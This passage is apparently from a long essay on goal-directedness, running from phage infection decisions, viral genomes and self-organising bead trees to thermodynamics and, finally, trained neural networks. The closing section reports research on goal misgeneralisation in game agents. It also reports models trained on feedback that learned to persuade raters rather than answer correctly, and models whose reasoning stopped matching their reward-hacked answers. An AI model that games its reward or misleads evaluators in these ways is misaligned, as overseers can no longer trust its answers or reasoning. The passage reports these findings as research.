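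In *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection* (2010), Zeng and colleagues watched labelled phages infect single cells. Their results suggest that each phage commits separately, and that the infection becomes dormant only if all the phages in the cell commit to dormancy. If three phages each had an 80% chance of committing to dormancy, all three would do so in 0.8³, or about 51%, of cases. Biologists call this a decision, though it needs only proteins that accumulate, decay and switch genes on and off.

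A protein called the repressor then keeps the phage dormant by blocking the genes that would kill the cell. The repressor increases its own production at moderate concentrations and reduces it at high ones, which keeps its level fairly steady. When the bacterium's DNA is badly damaged, a bacterial protein causes the repressor to cut itself in two. The blocked genes switch on, and the phage multiplies and leaves the cell.

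Mutations can interfere with this mechanism much as experimenters can interfere with a thermostat's sensor. One mutant phage has a repressor that doesn't respond to the damage signal, so the phage stays dormant in a dying cell. Another has a repressor that fails at about 42 °C. Warming the culture disables this repressor, as DNA damage normally would, so the phage bursts bacteria whose DNA is undamaged.

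Some phages also respond to signals from earlier infections. In *Communication between viruses guides lysis–lysogeny decisions*, Erez and colleagues (2017) infected the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* with the phage phi3T. They then filtered out the cells and phages and grew fresh bacteria in the used medium. When phi3T infected these bacteria, it killed fewer of them and became dormant more often.

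The cause was a peptide, a chain of six amino acids, which infected cells release. Early in an outbreak there is little of it, and a viral protein switches on a gene that favours killing the cell. Later, the peptide enters newly infected cells and binds to that protein, which stops it from switching on the gene. The concentration of the peptide thus depends on how many infections there have recently been. Synthetic peptide had the same effect, even though there had been no earlier infections. Related phages make different peptides, and each responds to its own.

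Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test should show that the peptide carries useful information. If an experimenter moved the peptide at random between crowded and sparse cultures, many phages would kill their host cells when hosts were scarce or stay dormant when hosts were plentiful, and would probably leave fewer descendants. For the test to give this result, viability must mean the success of the lineage. If it meant the survival of the infected cell, every decision to multiply would count as a failure because it kills the cell.

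### What a genome specifies

An experiment on tobacco mosaic virus comes close to a pure intervention test. Each virus particle consists of one RNA molecule inside a coat of about 2,100 identical proteins. In 1957 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Bea Singer took apart particles of two strains and built hybrids with the RNA of one and the coat of the other. Plants infected with the hybrids produced particles whose coats matched the strain that had supplied the RNA. The hybrid's coat helped deliver the infection but had no effect on what the plant then made.

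The RNA specifies a protein through the genetic code. Cells read a gene's message three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one of 20 amino acids or for a stop. Small adaptor molecules link triplets to amino acids, with a matching triplet at one end and an amino acid at the other. In 1962 François Chapeville and colleagues attached the amino acid cysteine to its adaptor and then chemically changed the cysteine into alanine. The protein-building machinery put alanine where the message specified cysteine because it matched the adaptor's triplet, not the amino acid. Which amino acid a triplet stands for therefore depends on the adaptors and the enzymes that attach amino acids to them.

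### A description and a machine to read it

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s why a reproducing system might keep its instructions separate from its machinery. He imagined a machine in three parts:

- a **constructor**, which builds any machine from a description of it;
- a **copier**, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a **controller**, which runs the other two in order and places the new description in the new machine.

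If this machine receives a description of itself, it can build another complete machine, description included. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, von Neumann avoided an endless series of descriptions within descriptions by using the same tape twice, once as instructions and once as something merely to copy. Pesavento describes a computer implementation in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

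The separation also makes some changes heritable. A fault in the description passes to every later copy, while a fault in the constructor may affect the next machine but doesn't change the description. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. In the Web of Stories interview *Automata akin to living cells*, the biologist Sydney Brenner says that von Neumann got it right but had no impact on biology, because biologists and mathematicians belonged to such different cultures.

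In these terms, a virus supplies a description and a few specialised parts, and the host supplies most of the constructor. Poliovirus comes close to the minimum a virus can supply, because its bare RNA can start an infection if it gets into a suitable cell.

The physicist Howard Pattee used von Neumann's idea to ask how a description can control matter while obeying the same laws as everything else. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee (2001) identifies two features of genes that make this possible. Different sequences have about the same energy, so no energy gradient determines which sequence a molecule has. The sequence also stays the same however fast the cell reads it, and a hurricane has no part comparable to a gene.

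A stored sequence has no effect until something reads it. Pattee argues that reading requires a flexible part, such as an enzyme or a switch, whose movement depends on both the stored record and the forces acting at the time. Physicists call the constraint on such a part "non-integrable". An ice skate is a simple mechanical example. Its position and direction take three numbers to describe, but at any moment it can only glide or turn, not slide sideways. A series of glides and turns can still take it anywhere on the rink. The constraint limits each movement but leaves many outcomes open, so a record can determine which one occurs.

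According to Pattee, a cell copies and translates all gene sequences in the same way. Differences between sequences start to affect the cell when the protein folds into a shape that can perform a function. Genes also need enzymes and RNA to be copied and translated, and earlier genes specified those enzymes and RNA. Pattee calls this mutual dependence "semantic closure". For a virus, this closure has to include the host.

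Kunnas's definition leaves open exactly what it takes for a system to *carry* a specification, and Pattee's account helps fill that gap. A plausible requirement is a stable part that could be in many states of similar energy, together with something that reads it. Meeting this requirement isn't enough for having an end, because a random stretch of DNA could meet it.

Pattee also claims that if we describe a controller and what it controls as a single physical system, we can no longer distinguish the control from the rest of the dynamics. That seems too strong. A complete physical description of tobacco mosaic virus in a leaf would still predict different coats for different RNAs, and we can find what the RNA controls by comparing those predictions.

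Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, raise a more serious objection to explanations of this sort. If physical constraints fully explain a behaviour, its end seems to have no separate effect. They therefore look for an additional, measurable effect of ends, perhaps greater unpredictability in an organism's behaviour. Nothing about viruses seems to require such an effect. Saying that a viral genome specifies an end describes what its sequence does and doesn't require a further cause.

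### The dispute over the genetic program

Mayr classifies a process as goal-directed if a program guides it, and his main example is the genome. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith similarly argued in *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000) that a gene carries information about an outcome because natural selection favoured the gene for producing it. Weather also affects how an organism grows, but it didn't evolve to have that effect, so in his sense it carries no information about growth.

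The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith took a narrower view in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, published the same year. He argued that genes code only for the order of amino acids in proteins. The code explains how a cell strings amino acids together correctly. The protein's effects then depend on ordinary chemistry and its surroundings, and calling an eye or a migration "coded" adds no explanation.

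Developmental systems theorists, including Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, object to giving genes a privileged role in development. In many turtle species, the temperature of the eggs determines the sex of the young. Changing the temperature while keeping the genes fixed changes the outcome, just as changing a gene does at a fixed temperature. These theorists ask why only genes should count as information.

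Genes allow much finer control than temperature does. Warming turtle eggs may change the sex of the hatchlings, while changing letters in a gene can produce an enormous number of different proteins. The turtle also carries its genes with it, whereas the temperature is a property of the nest. These are good reasons to treat genes differently from temperature, but they don't show that genes specify ends.

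Lambda's repressor helps show what each side gets right. Its gene specifies a chain of 236 amino acids, and no part of the sequence encodes the instruction "leave when the host's DNA is damaged". The phage tends to leave then because of how the folded protein interacts with the bacterium's damage signal. Godfrey-Smith is right that the code itself specifies nothing beyond the protein. But changing the gene changes when the phage leaves, and it is hard to explain the difference between the mutants without mentioning their genes.

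Changing a virus's genome can redirect the virus as well as disable it. Yoichi and colleagues (2005), in *Alteration of tail fiber protein gp38 enables T2 phage to infect Escherichia coli O157:H7*, replaced tail-fibre genes in the phage T2 with genes from another phage. The altered phage infected a dangerous strain of *E. coli* that ordinary T2 can't infect. A genome therefore specifies ends indirectly, by specifying parts whose interactions give the system a direction. The same is true of *E. coli*'s chemotaxis, where the steady level of activity depends on how fast two enzymes work and isn't written as a number in the DNA.

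Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, attacks Mayr's idea of a program from another direction, drawing on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a given end. Hulswit makes two main objections:

- *The definition fits laws of nature.* Leave out "coded or prearranged information", whose meaning he finds unclear, and the law of gravity also controls a process and leads it to an end. A falling stone would then have a program too.
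- *A program is the wrong sort of thing to be a cause in Mayr's sense.* Mayr wanted a material cause that exists before the process it directs. But the same information can exist in different materials, so it is something general, whereas causes of that sort are particular events or facts. Hulswit concludes that programs are good examples of what Peirce called final causes: general types of outcome that a process can reach by different routes.

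The objection about laws works only if we leave out the words that distinguish a program from a law. Fraenkel-Conrat and Singer could change the RNA in one batch of virus particles, but nobody can change the law of gravity for one stone alone. The objection about causes is right that information is general, but a particular RNA molecule has its sequence at a definite time and place. Similarly, a key's shape helps to explain why a lock opened, even though other keys could share that shape. Hulswit has a stronger point when he asks how one program can lead to the same general end in different circumstances. Mayr's definition doesn't explain that, though in many cases feedback does.

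### Copying without a code

Prions can reproduce a pattern without a coded description of it. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold on contact. In scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, the animal's own gene supplies the amino acid sequence, and the prion passes on only the fold. Mice without the gene don't develop the disease, because they have no protein to convert.

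A prion protein can misfold in several ways, and each fold tends to produce more of itself and its own pattern of disease. Prions therefore transmit information, but the fold is both the template and the product, whereas a viral gene can remain unexpressed beside a protein that doesn't match it. A prion also can't detect a badly copied fold. It grows more like a crystal, and Kunnas excludes crystals because they can't detect and correct errors, so it is odd that he elsewhere ranks telic systems "from prions to civilizations".

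### Applying the three questions

After the thermostat, viruses are the clearest example considered so far of a system with a specification. The hybrid tobacco viruses had a specification that didn't match their current state, just as a thermostat's setting doesn't match the room's temperature right after someone turns the dial. A virion keeps its specification while inactive, so having one doesn't make a system active.

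Only some viruses detect and correct departures. Coronaviruses and T4 correct copying errors, and dormant lambda regulates the level of its repressor. Polio has a genome and replicates successfully in its host, but it has no proofreading. On a strict reading of Kunnas's test, a cell infected with polio should fail unless one counts the host's regulation or finds another correcting mechanism. To keep all viruses in the telic class, he would have to relax the requirement he uses to exclude hurricanes.

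Kunnas says that the viral loop dies if it can't correct itself, but a T4 infection ends when it succeeds, because success bursts the cell. Later infections depend on that success, but they belong to the lineage, which he doesn't count as telic. Dormant lambda fits the viability condition better, since it stays dormant only while it maintains its supply of repressor. Virions don't fit the condition at all. In 2014 researchers reported that a giant virus from Siberian permafrost could still infect amoebae after about 30,000 years, so it had lasted that long without achieving any end.

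## Metal beads that move towards electric current

Metal beads in a dish of oil join into a branching structure under high voltage. The structure moves to where it receives more current and reassembles when someone breaks it. The beads do this without holding a specification, whereas a virus particle can hold one for thousands of years without acting on it. Hurricanes also need an energy supply, but the surrounding winds carry them towards warm water or away from it. The beads' movement is closer to a search for energy, so they are a harder case for anyone who wants to exclude such patterns from the telic class.

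### Trees in a dish

In *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, into a 15-centimetre dish with a shallow layer of viscous oil. One electrode hung about 4 centimetres above the oil, and the other was a metal ring in the oil around the beads. They applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts. The voltage makes one side of each bead more positive and the other more negative, so the beads attract one another. It also stirs the oil.

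The beads start at the centre of the dish and gather into strings that grow outwards. When one string touches the ring, the current rises sharply, and the beads form a "tree" with a trunk and swaying branches. The tree's shape differs from trial to trial. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, report that charge builds up on the surface of the oil and enters the tree through the beads at its tips. The current through the tree creates the forces that hold it together, so the tree falls apart if someone switches off the voltage.

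The 2015 experiments tested the tree's movement and its recovery from damage:

- **Gates.** With the upper electrode off centre, two plastic gates confined the foot of an unbranched tree to a part of the ring where it drew less current. It moved back and forth between them. When the experimenters opened a gate, it moved to a place where it drew more.
- **Tilting.** They tipped the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which shifted a tree away from its preferred place. It went back once the dish was level.
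- **Coating.** They coated part of the ring with a material of high electrical resistance. A tree moved up to the edge of the coating, then backed away.
- **Small trees.** They arranged 20 beads as several short trees, such as ten pairs, and tilted the dish repeatedly. The beads tended to regroup into longer trees, which carry more current.
- **Damage.** When they broke off a branch, the loose beads reattached, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current returned to its earlier level.

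The experimenters reported these results as rates of entropy production:

Σ = *V* *I* / *T*

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* the current and *T* the absolute temperature. At 26,000 volts, 50 millionths of an ampere and 300 kelvin, the system turns 1.3 joules a second into heat and produces about 4.3 millijoules per kelvin of entropy each second.

### What "end-directed" means here

Kondepudi and colleagues call the system end-directed because it reaches almost the same rate of entropy production by many routes and with trees of many shapes. They compare it to a closed chemical mixture, for which thermodynamics fixes the final state but not the path to it. By that standard, a red-hot iron cooling on a bench is also end-directed. The term therefore covers what Mayr called teleomatic processes and does not imply that the tree has a goal the way a thermostat does.

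It is also hard to say which end state the tree approaches, because the voltage was constant and the temperature varied by less than a tenth of a degree. Under these conditions, "more entropy production", "more current" and "less resistance" all describe the same readings. The experimenters accept this, and chose entropy production because it applies to every system away from equilibrium. They also say that no theory explains why the current rises and the forces and flows in the dish are too complex for an analytical explanation.

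Nothing in the tree looks like a specification. The beads are interchangeable, and there is no part an experimenter could alter to make the tree move towards less current. Coating the ring redirects the tree, but only by changing the forces on the beads. The tree also has no reading that could be false. An experimenter could probably drag it to a place with less current using a charged rod, but the rod would do this by pulling on the beads, whereas the cold pack affected the thermostat by making its sensor give a false reading.

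The tree needs current to exist, and it can get more current by moving. This goes beyond anything a hurricane does. But the tree between the gates held together on the smaller current, so it did not need to move to a better place to survive.

### Droplets that leave a maze

Some droplets get out of a maze with no signal from the exit. *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes droplets about 4 millimetres across, made from two polymers and placed in acidic water. A porous shell forms on each droplet and slowly releases one of the polymers, which lowers the surface tension of the water nearby. The resulting flow pushes the droplet away from where the polymer is most concentrated.

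At a junction between a dead end and an open channel, polymer builds up in the dead end because it can't spread any further, so the droplet tends to move into the open channel. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "chemical echolocation". It works only if the polymer spreads much faster than the droplet wanders by chance, and the droplet responds before it overshoots into the dead end.

They ran 60 droplets through a maze with 17 junctions. On average, a droplet chose correctly on its first attempt at about 80% of the junctions and left the maze after a little over five minutes. If the choices were independent, that would mean 3.4 mistakes per run, compared with 8.5 for a droplet choosing at random. In a simulation of the same maze, agents repelled by their own chemical took 78 minutes on average. Agents attracted by a chemical source near the exit took 191 minutes, because the signal from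 a distant source was weaker than their random motion.

*Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients*, by Čejková, Novák and colleagues, describes droplets that do need an outside signal. The droplets were made of decanol, an alcohol, and moved towards salt. When the experimenters added salt to alternate ends of a pool, a droplet changed direction each time. Between two sources, it moved towards the stronger one.

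These droplets resemble *E. coli* more than the beads do, because changing a droplet's composition can change whether a chemical attracts or repels it. One might call that composition a specification. But in *E. coli*, a mutation can block the signal from the receptors to the motors while the motors keep turning. In the maze droplets, the same polymer provides both guidance and propulsion, so stopping its release to remove the guidance would also stop the droplet from swimming.

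The exit was a goal only for the experimenters. If they had wanted the droplets to reach a closed chamber at the end of a side passage, the same mechanism would still have driven the droplets away from it.

### Moving patterns in a computer

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change step by step according to the same rule. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At each step, the rule takes a weighted average of the values within a certain distance of the cell, and a fixed function of this average determines how much the cell's value rises or falls. With suitable rules and starting values, some patterns move across the grid and keep their shape.

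In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) added blind regions, which supply no information to the cells around them. A cell near a blind region averages only over the cells it can still read. They started four kinds of pattern in ten environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blind regions or travel along their edges, and the fourth usually broke down on contact. "Agnosiophobia" means fear of the unknown, but Cool and colleagues say the avoidance involves no explicit representation of danger.

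To find out what caused the turns, they placed a small blind patch on each active cell of each pattern, one at a time. A patch on one side generally turned the pattern towards the other side. The patches that caused the sharpest turns lay next to those that destroyed the pattern, and sharp turns happened only when the pattern became badly distorted and took a long time to recover.

Their explanation uses attractors. The pattern's shape is an attractor, so it returns after any disturbance the pattern survives. The rule treats all directions alike, so nothing restores the pattern's old heading. A disturbance that takes the pattern near the edge of the attractor's basin can therefore leave it with its old shape and a new heading. The fourth pattern's heading was also free to change, but most disturbances to its front destroyed it before it could turn.

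Heylighen's definition of a goal would exclude these patterns because it requires an attractor far from equilibrium, and Lenia's rule contains nothing corresponding to energy. Cool and colleagues suggest that one might measure goal-directedness without reference to energy, using features such as the shape of the basin and the number of free directions. A ball in a bowl would then be on the same scale as a human being. They leave open whether such a measure would work.

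Cool and colleagues argue convincingly against using energy as the criterion. Heylighen's condition counts hurricanes as goal-directed and, read strictly, would exclude a thermostat simulated on a computer, even if the simulation had a setting that someone could change. The shape of the basin is a less convincing replacement. It describes which disturbances a pattern recovers from, but it need not make the pattern turn in a useful direction. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns could have turned towards the blind regions instead of away from them.

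Lenia patterns also carry no obvious specification. Changing the rule would change how a pattern behaves, but the same rule operates in every empty cell, so it is more like a law of nature than a genome. As with a hurricane, there is no separate record of the pattern's shape that the actual shape could differ from.

### The least heat a copy can release

The physicist Jeremy England approached the relation between life and energy by asking how much heat a system must release when it copies itself. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, starts from a dish that contains one bacterium and its food. After one division time, it almost certainly contains two bacteria. He then considers how likely the dish would be to return to its first condition in the same length of time, with one of the cells turned back into food. If *p* is that probability, then:

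*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln(1/*p*)

*Q* is the average heat released, *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and Δ*S* is the change in entropy inside the dish, in units of *k*. The less likely the reversal, the more entropy the forward process has to produce.

Nobody can calculate *p* for a bacterium, but it must be smaller than the probability that all the bonds between amino acids in the cell's proteins break spontaneously. England puts the lifetime of such a bond at about 600 years. The probability that it breaks within a 20-minute division is therefore about 1 in 16 million, and ln(16 million) is 16.6. The most likely reversal involves two cells falling apart, because while one fell apart, the other would probably divide. That doubles the figure to about 33 for each bond. He allows up to 10 more for the entropy lost in assembling a cell, which gives a minimum of about 43 *kT* per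 bond. The measured heat is about 220 *kT* per bond, roughly five times the minimum.

The version published in 2013 gave a similar result, which MIT News reported as at most about six times the minimum. England's 2012 draft used a higher estimate of the minimum and put the ratio below three.

The result is often stated in terms of rates. If *g* is how often each copier makes a copy, and δ is how often each one decays back into exactly the materials it came from, then the entropy produced per copy is at least ln(*g*/δ). England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. He calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so the same reaction would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole to copy DNA at that speed, which is more than it can.

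Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that this interpretation can't be right. He extends the formula to a population of *n* copiers:

σ ≥ ln(*g*/δ) + ln *n*

The entropy σ produced in making one copier is a fixed, finite number. If *g* is a thousand times δ, the right-hand side is 6.9 for one copier and 20.7 for a million, and it rises without limit as the population grows. No finite σ can satisfy this, so the assumption that both rates stay constant per copier must be wrong.

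A copier can decay by the exact reverse of copying, but then the rate per copier depends on the size of the population. Or it can decay at a constant rate into different waste products, through a separate process with no general connection to copying. RNA seems to decay in the second way. Joining the strands releases a group of phosphates, which does not reattach when water later breaks the RNA.

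Kolchinsky does not dispute the general inequality. It sets a minimum on the heat that a system must release in changing between any two conditions, whether or not anything copies itself. It doesn't imply that bacteria divide in order to release heat. England himself stresses that a list of atomic positions doesn't identify a bacterium. A microbiologist has to say which arrangements count as one cell and which as two before a physicist can calculate the minimum heat that division must release.

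### Dissipative adaptation

England's second idea, which he calls dissipative adaptation, is about a group of particles that an outside force, such as light or vibration, keeps disturbing. The particles have to get over energy barriers to rearrange themselves, which is easier when their arrangement absorbs energy from that particular force. If the energy then escapes as heat, they are unlikely to go back. Over time, the group may drift into arrangements that look well matched to the force.

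Its mathematical basis is a formula from Perunov, Marsland and England, in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, breaks it into three factors. With energies in units of *kT*, the probability of ending in state B, divided by the probability of ending in state C, is:

exp(−Δ*E*) × *r* × (average of exp(−*W*) on the way to C) / (average of exp(−*W*) on the way to B)

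Δ*E* is the energy of B minus that of C. The factor *r* compares how easily the system could return from each state if the outside force ran in reverse. *W* is the work dissipated along the way.

Suppose B and C have equal energies and *r* is 1. If every path to B dissipates 3 units and every path to C dissipates 1, then B is *e*², or 7.4, times as likely as C. If *r* is 0.1 instead, B is 0.74 times as likely as C. B can also lose its advantage if dissipation varies between its paths. If half of the paths to B dissipate 6 units and the other half none, the average is still 3, but with *r* at 1, B is 0.73 times as likely as C.

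The formula is a derived result, but England only conjectures that the mechanism explains much of the order in living things. In the abstract of *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015), he proposes a general mechanism that "may be applicable" to a broad class of systems. Ueltzhöffer reports that simulations have since shown driven systems organising themselves into states that depend on their history of dissipation.

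*W* is the work dissipated on the way to a state. A system could dissipate a lot while getting there and very little afterwards, so the formula does not imply that systems tend towards ever more dissipation.

### Are agents only routes for using up energy?

Stanley Salthe, a theoretical biologist, goes much further than England's results. In *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production*, he argues that living things and tornadoes alike serve the universe's movement towards equilibrium. For him, a purpose is a special kind of function, and a function is a special kind of physical tendency. On this view, an agent is only a more elaborate way to use up gradients. Organisms also act to preserve themselves, but within this larger process, and they can reach energy sources that tornadoes can't.

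Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, bases practical advice on a similar idea. Its writers hold that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and conclude that people should speed up this process by developing technology, including AI, faster. That conclusion also requires the premise that people ought to promote whatever thermodynamics favours, which physics cannot establish.

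A physical theory of intelligence can include goals. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) measures an agent's effect by the dissipation it causes in its surroundings, minus the dissipation that would have occurred if it had done nothing. By that measure alone, a spark that sets fire to a dry forest would score extremely high. But Fagan then applies a separate mathematical operation that keeps only the part of the effect that serves a goal, which somebody has to specify beforehand. Fagan defines intelligence as that part per unit of information irreversibly processed.

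Djordjevic (2026) makes a similar point more openly in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*. He writes that hurricanes and flames also build order, so a definition of intelligence has to count only the internal structure that helps a system predict and control what matters to it. What matters is a parameter of his framework, and he says physics alone does not provide it.

### Which path does the second law choose?

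A dry log can burn in an hour, rot over decades or lie in a shed until someone makes a chair from it. All of these raise total entropy. The second law rules out the ash and smoke turning back into a log, but it doesn't determine which of the permitted things will happen or how soon.

Rod Swenson, who works on the thermodynamics of living things, agrees. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami quote his remark that the second law is "mute" on the choice of path. He therefore proposes a further law, that a system takes whichever available path uses up its gradients fastest under the existing constraints. This is a version of the principle of maximum entropy production, and the strong form of the challenge depends on something like it.

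The bead trees fit the principle of maximum entropy production, and so do carbon nanotubes that organise themselves in another experiment. *Nanotubes self-organize and wiggle* (Schwink, 2015) describes the nanotubes as evidence for the principle. An ordinary resistor at constant voltage does not fit it, because its resistance usually rises as current heats it. If its temperature goes from 300 to 330 kelvin and its resistance increases by a tenth, its rate of entropy production falls by about 17%. Kondepudi and colleagues (2020) give the resistor as a counterexample and note that systems close to equilibrium settle where the rate is lowest. They remain largely agnostic about whether maximum entropy production drives evolution.

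Living things are a further difficulty for the principle because they can slow their own dissipation. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn uses up their energy more slowly than one that eats them at once. Swenson answers that living things slow dissipation locally in order to reach energy that is distant in space or time. Froese and colleagues object that what happens under physical laws doesn't depend on the future, so a path can't be favoured now because of the dissipation it will make possible next winter. Swenson's answer also makes the principle very hard to test, because if eating the nuts and saving them both support it, it is unclear what a squirrel could do that would count against it.

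Ueltzhöffer offers the challengers a better reply, which doesn't require every system to dissipate as fast as possible. Dissipative structures run on energy differences, and their organisation creates smaller differences that other structures can use. The further a structure is from the original source, the less energy it can waste. A structure that wastes little can still use up energy that would otherwise have stayed where it was, so the second law can favour it over no structure at all. Storing information that doesn't help predict the surroundings also dissipates at least a minimum amount of work, so efficient structures should come to hold mostly useful information.

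This may help explain why systems with memories exist, but it doesn't explain what they pursue. For example, a leaf infected with tobacco mosaic virus presumably uses about as much energy to make one strain's coat as the other's, so its energy supply doesn't determine which coat it makes.

The challengers can reply that the viruses' RNA sequences are products of a long history of dissipation, and that reading them requires energy. Defenders of the distinction between telic and non-telic systems can agree with both points, since a specification works through ordinary physics and every telic system needs a gradient to run on. But a history of dissipation explains, at most, how the RNA came to have its sequence, and one still has to know that sequence to predict what the leaf will make next week.

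## Trained networks and language-model agents

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as text into an output. Like the RNA in a virus particle, the weights can lie unused for years and have no effect until something reads them. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most systems that people now call AI agents are language models running inside a program that lets them use tools. If such a system has a goal, it isn't obvious which part carries it.

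### Three candidates

At least three systems could be the telic one:

- **The training process.** A program gives the network examples to learn from or a game to play, scores the output, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The score is a "loss" if lower is better and a "reward" if higher is better.
- **The trained network by itself.** Its weights no longer change. It receives an input and computes an output.
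- **The network in a loop.** A program gives the network a task, carries out the actions it outputs, adds the results to its next input, and repeats. The program may also keep a memory.

*Telic Systems* counts both the training process and the agent loop as telic. In training, the reward specifies the goal and changes to the weights correct errors. In the loop, the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the input) sets the objective, tool outputs reveal errors, and further tool calls correct them. Kunnas denies that a bare text predictor is telic "in the strong sense", because it is only what the loop runs on. A game-playing network does count as telic while it plays, but as a different system from the process that trained it.

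Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Bent argues that an agent must measurably change its surroundings, pursue objectives over several steps, and keep track of the state of those surroundings between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these criteria, and neither do models that process each input afresh. Bent also requires goals that adapt to the environment, which would exclude a thermostat.

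The training process can look like a ball in a bowl. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)²/2. The slope of the loss is *w* − 3, and each update moves the weight a little way down it:

new *w* = *w* − 0.1 × (*w* − 3)

The weight starts at 0 and moves to 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and so on towards 3, much as the ball in syrup approached the bottom. But whereas forces moved the ball, the weight changes because a program computes the slope by comparing the network's outputs with a list of right answers, and then overwrites a number in memory. If someone relabels every cat in the list as a dog, the same program on the same computer will train the network to call cats dogs. Relabelling is like turning the thermostat's dial, and a bug that misreports the score would be like the cold pack on its sensor. Kunnas seems right about the training process, except on viability, because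 a run that never reduces its loss keeps running and using electricity until somebody stops it.

The text predictor is harder to classify. Given one passage, it outputs a probability for each possible next token and stops, without comparing anything with a target. But to write a whole sentence, a program has to add each new token to the text and run the network again, which creates a small loop where the network's output becomes part of its next input.

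Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found that language models writing rhymed verse prepare for a rhyme before they reach it. Adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity at the end of one line changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. The effect appeared even in small models, with as few as a billion weights.

So a text predictor can carry a specification of something several words ahead, and it passes the intervention test. The experiment doesn't test for correction, which would require disturbing the line halfway through and checking whether the model still reached the rhyme. Kunnas's verdict is therefore better supported for a single prediction than for a model writing a poem.

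### The agent that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the networks became good at reaching it.

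Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues something other than what it was trained for. The agent still hit the coin fairly often, since the coin could lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

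The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same points in training, and training can correct only differences that affect the reward. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

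Experiments with mazes make it less plausible that the agent had only learned to press "right", which would be a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It did so in mazes it had never seen, where no fixed series of turns would have got it there. In another game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

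Different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The agents trained on CoinRun had an "actor", which picked moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The actor learned to favour a direction, while the critic learned to favour a location.

A faulty reward causes a separate problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. In the report's example, systems trained on human feedback about their answers became better at convincing the people giving it that the answers were correct, but did not answer correctly more often.

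Language models can misgeneralise in the same way as the coin agent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the models learned to pursue that position instead of the right answer. Their written reasoning also stopped matching their choices, so it would not have been a reliable guide to what they were pursuing.

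A network's whole training history may determine what it pursues, if the reward doesn't. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

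Each object gets a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent without consistent preferences, but scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted these agents' more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required consistent preferences, since the agents had only ever had one object to find.

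Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. Agents still valued features of their first object after three million steps of training on another. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Either result would have been hard to predict from the reward.

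### The prompt and its reader

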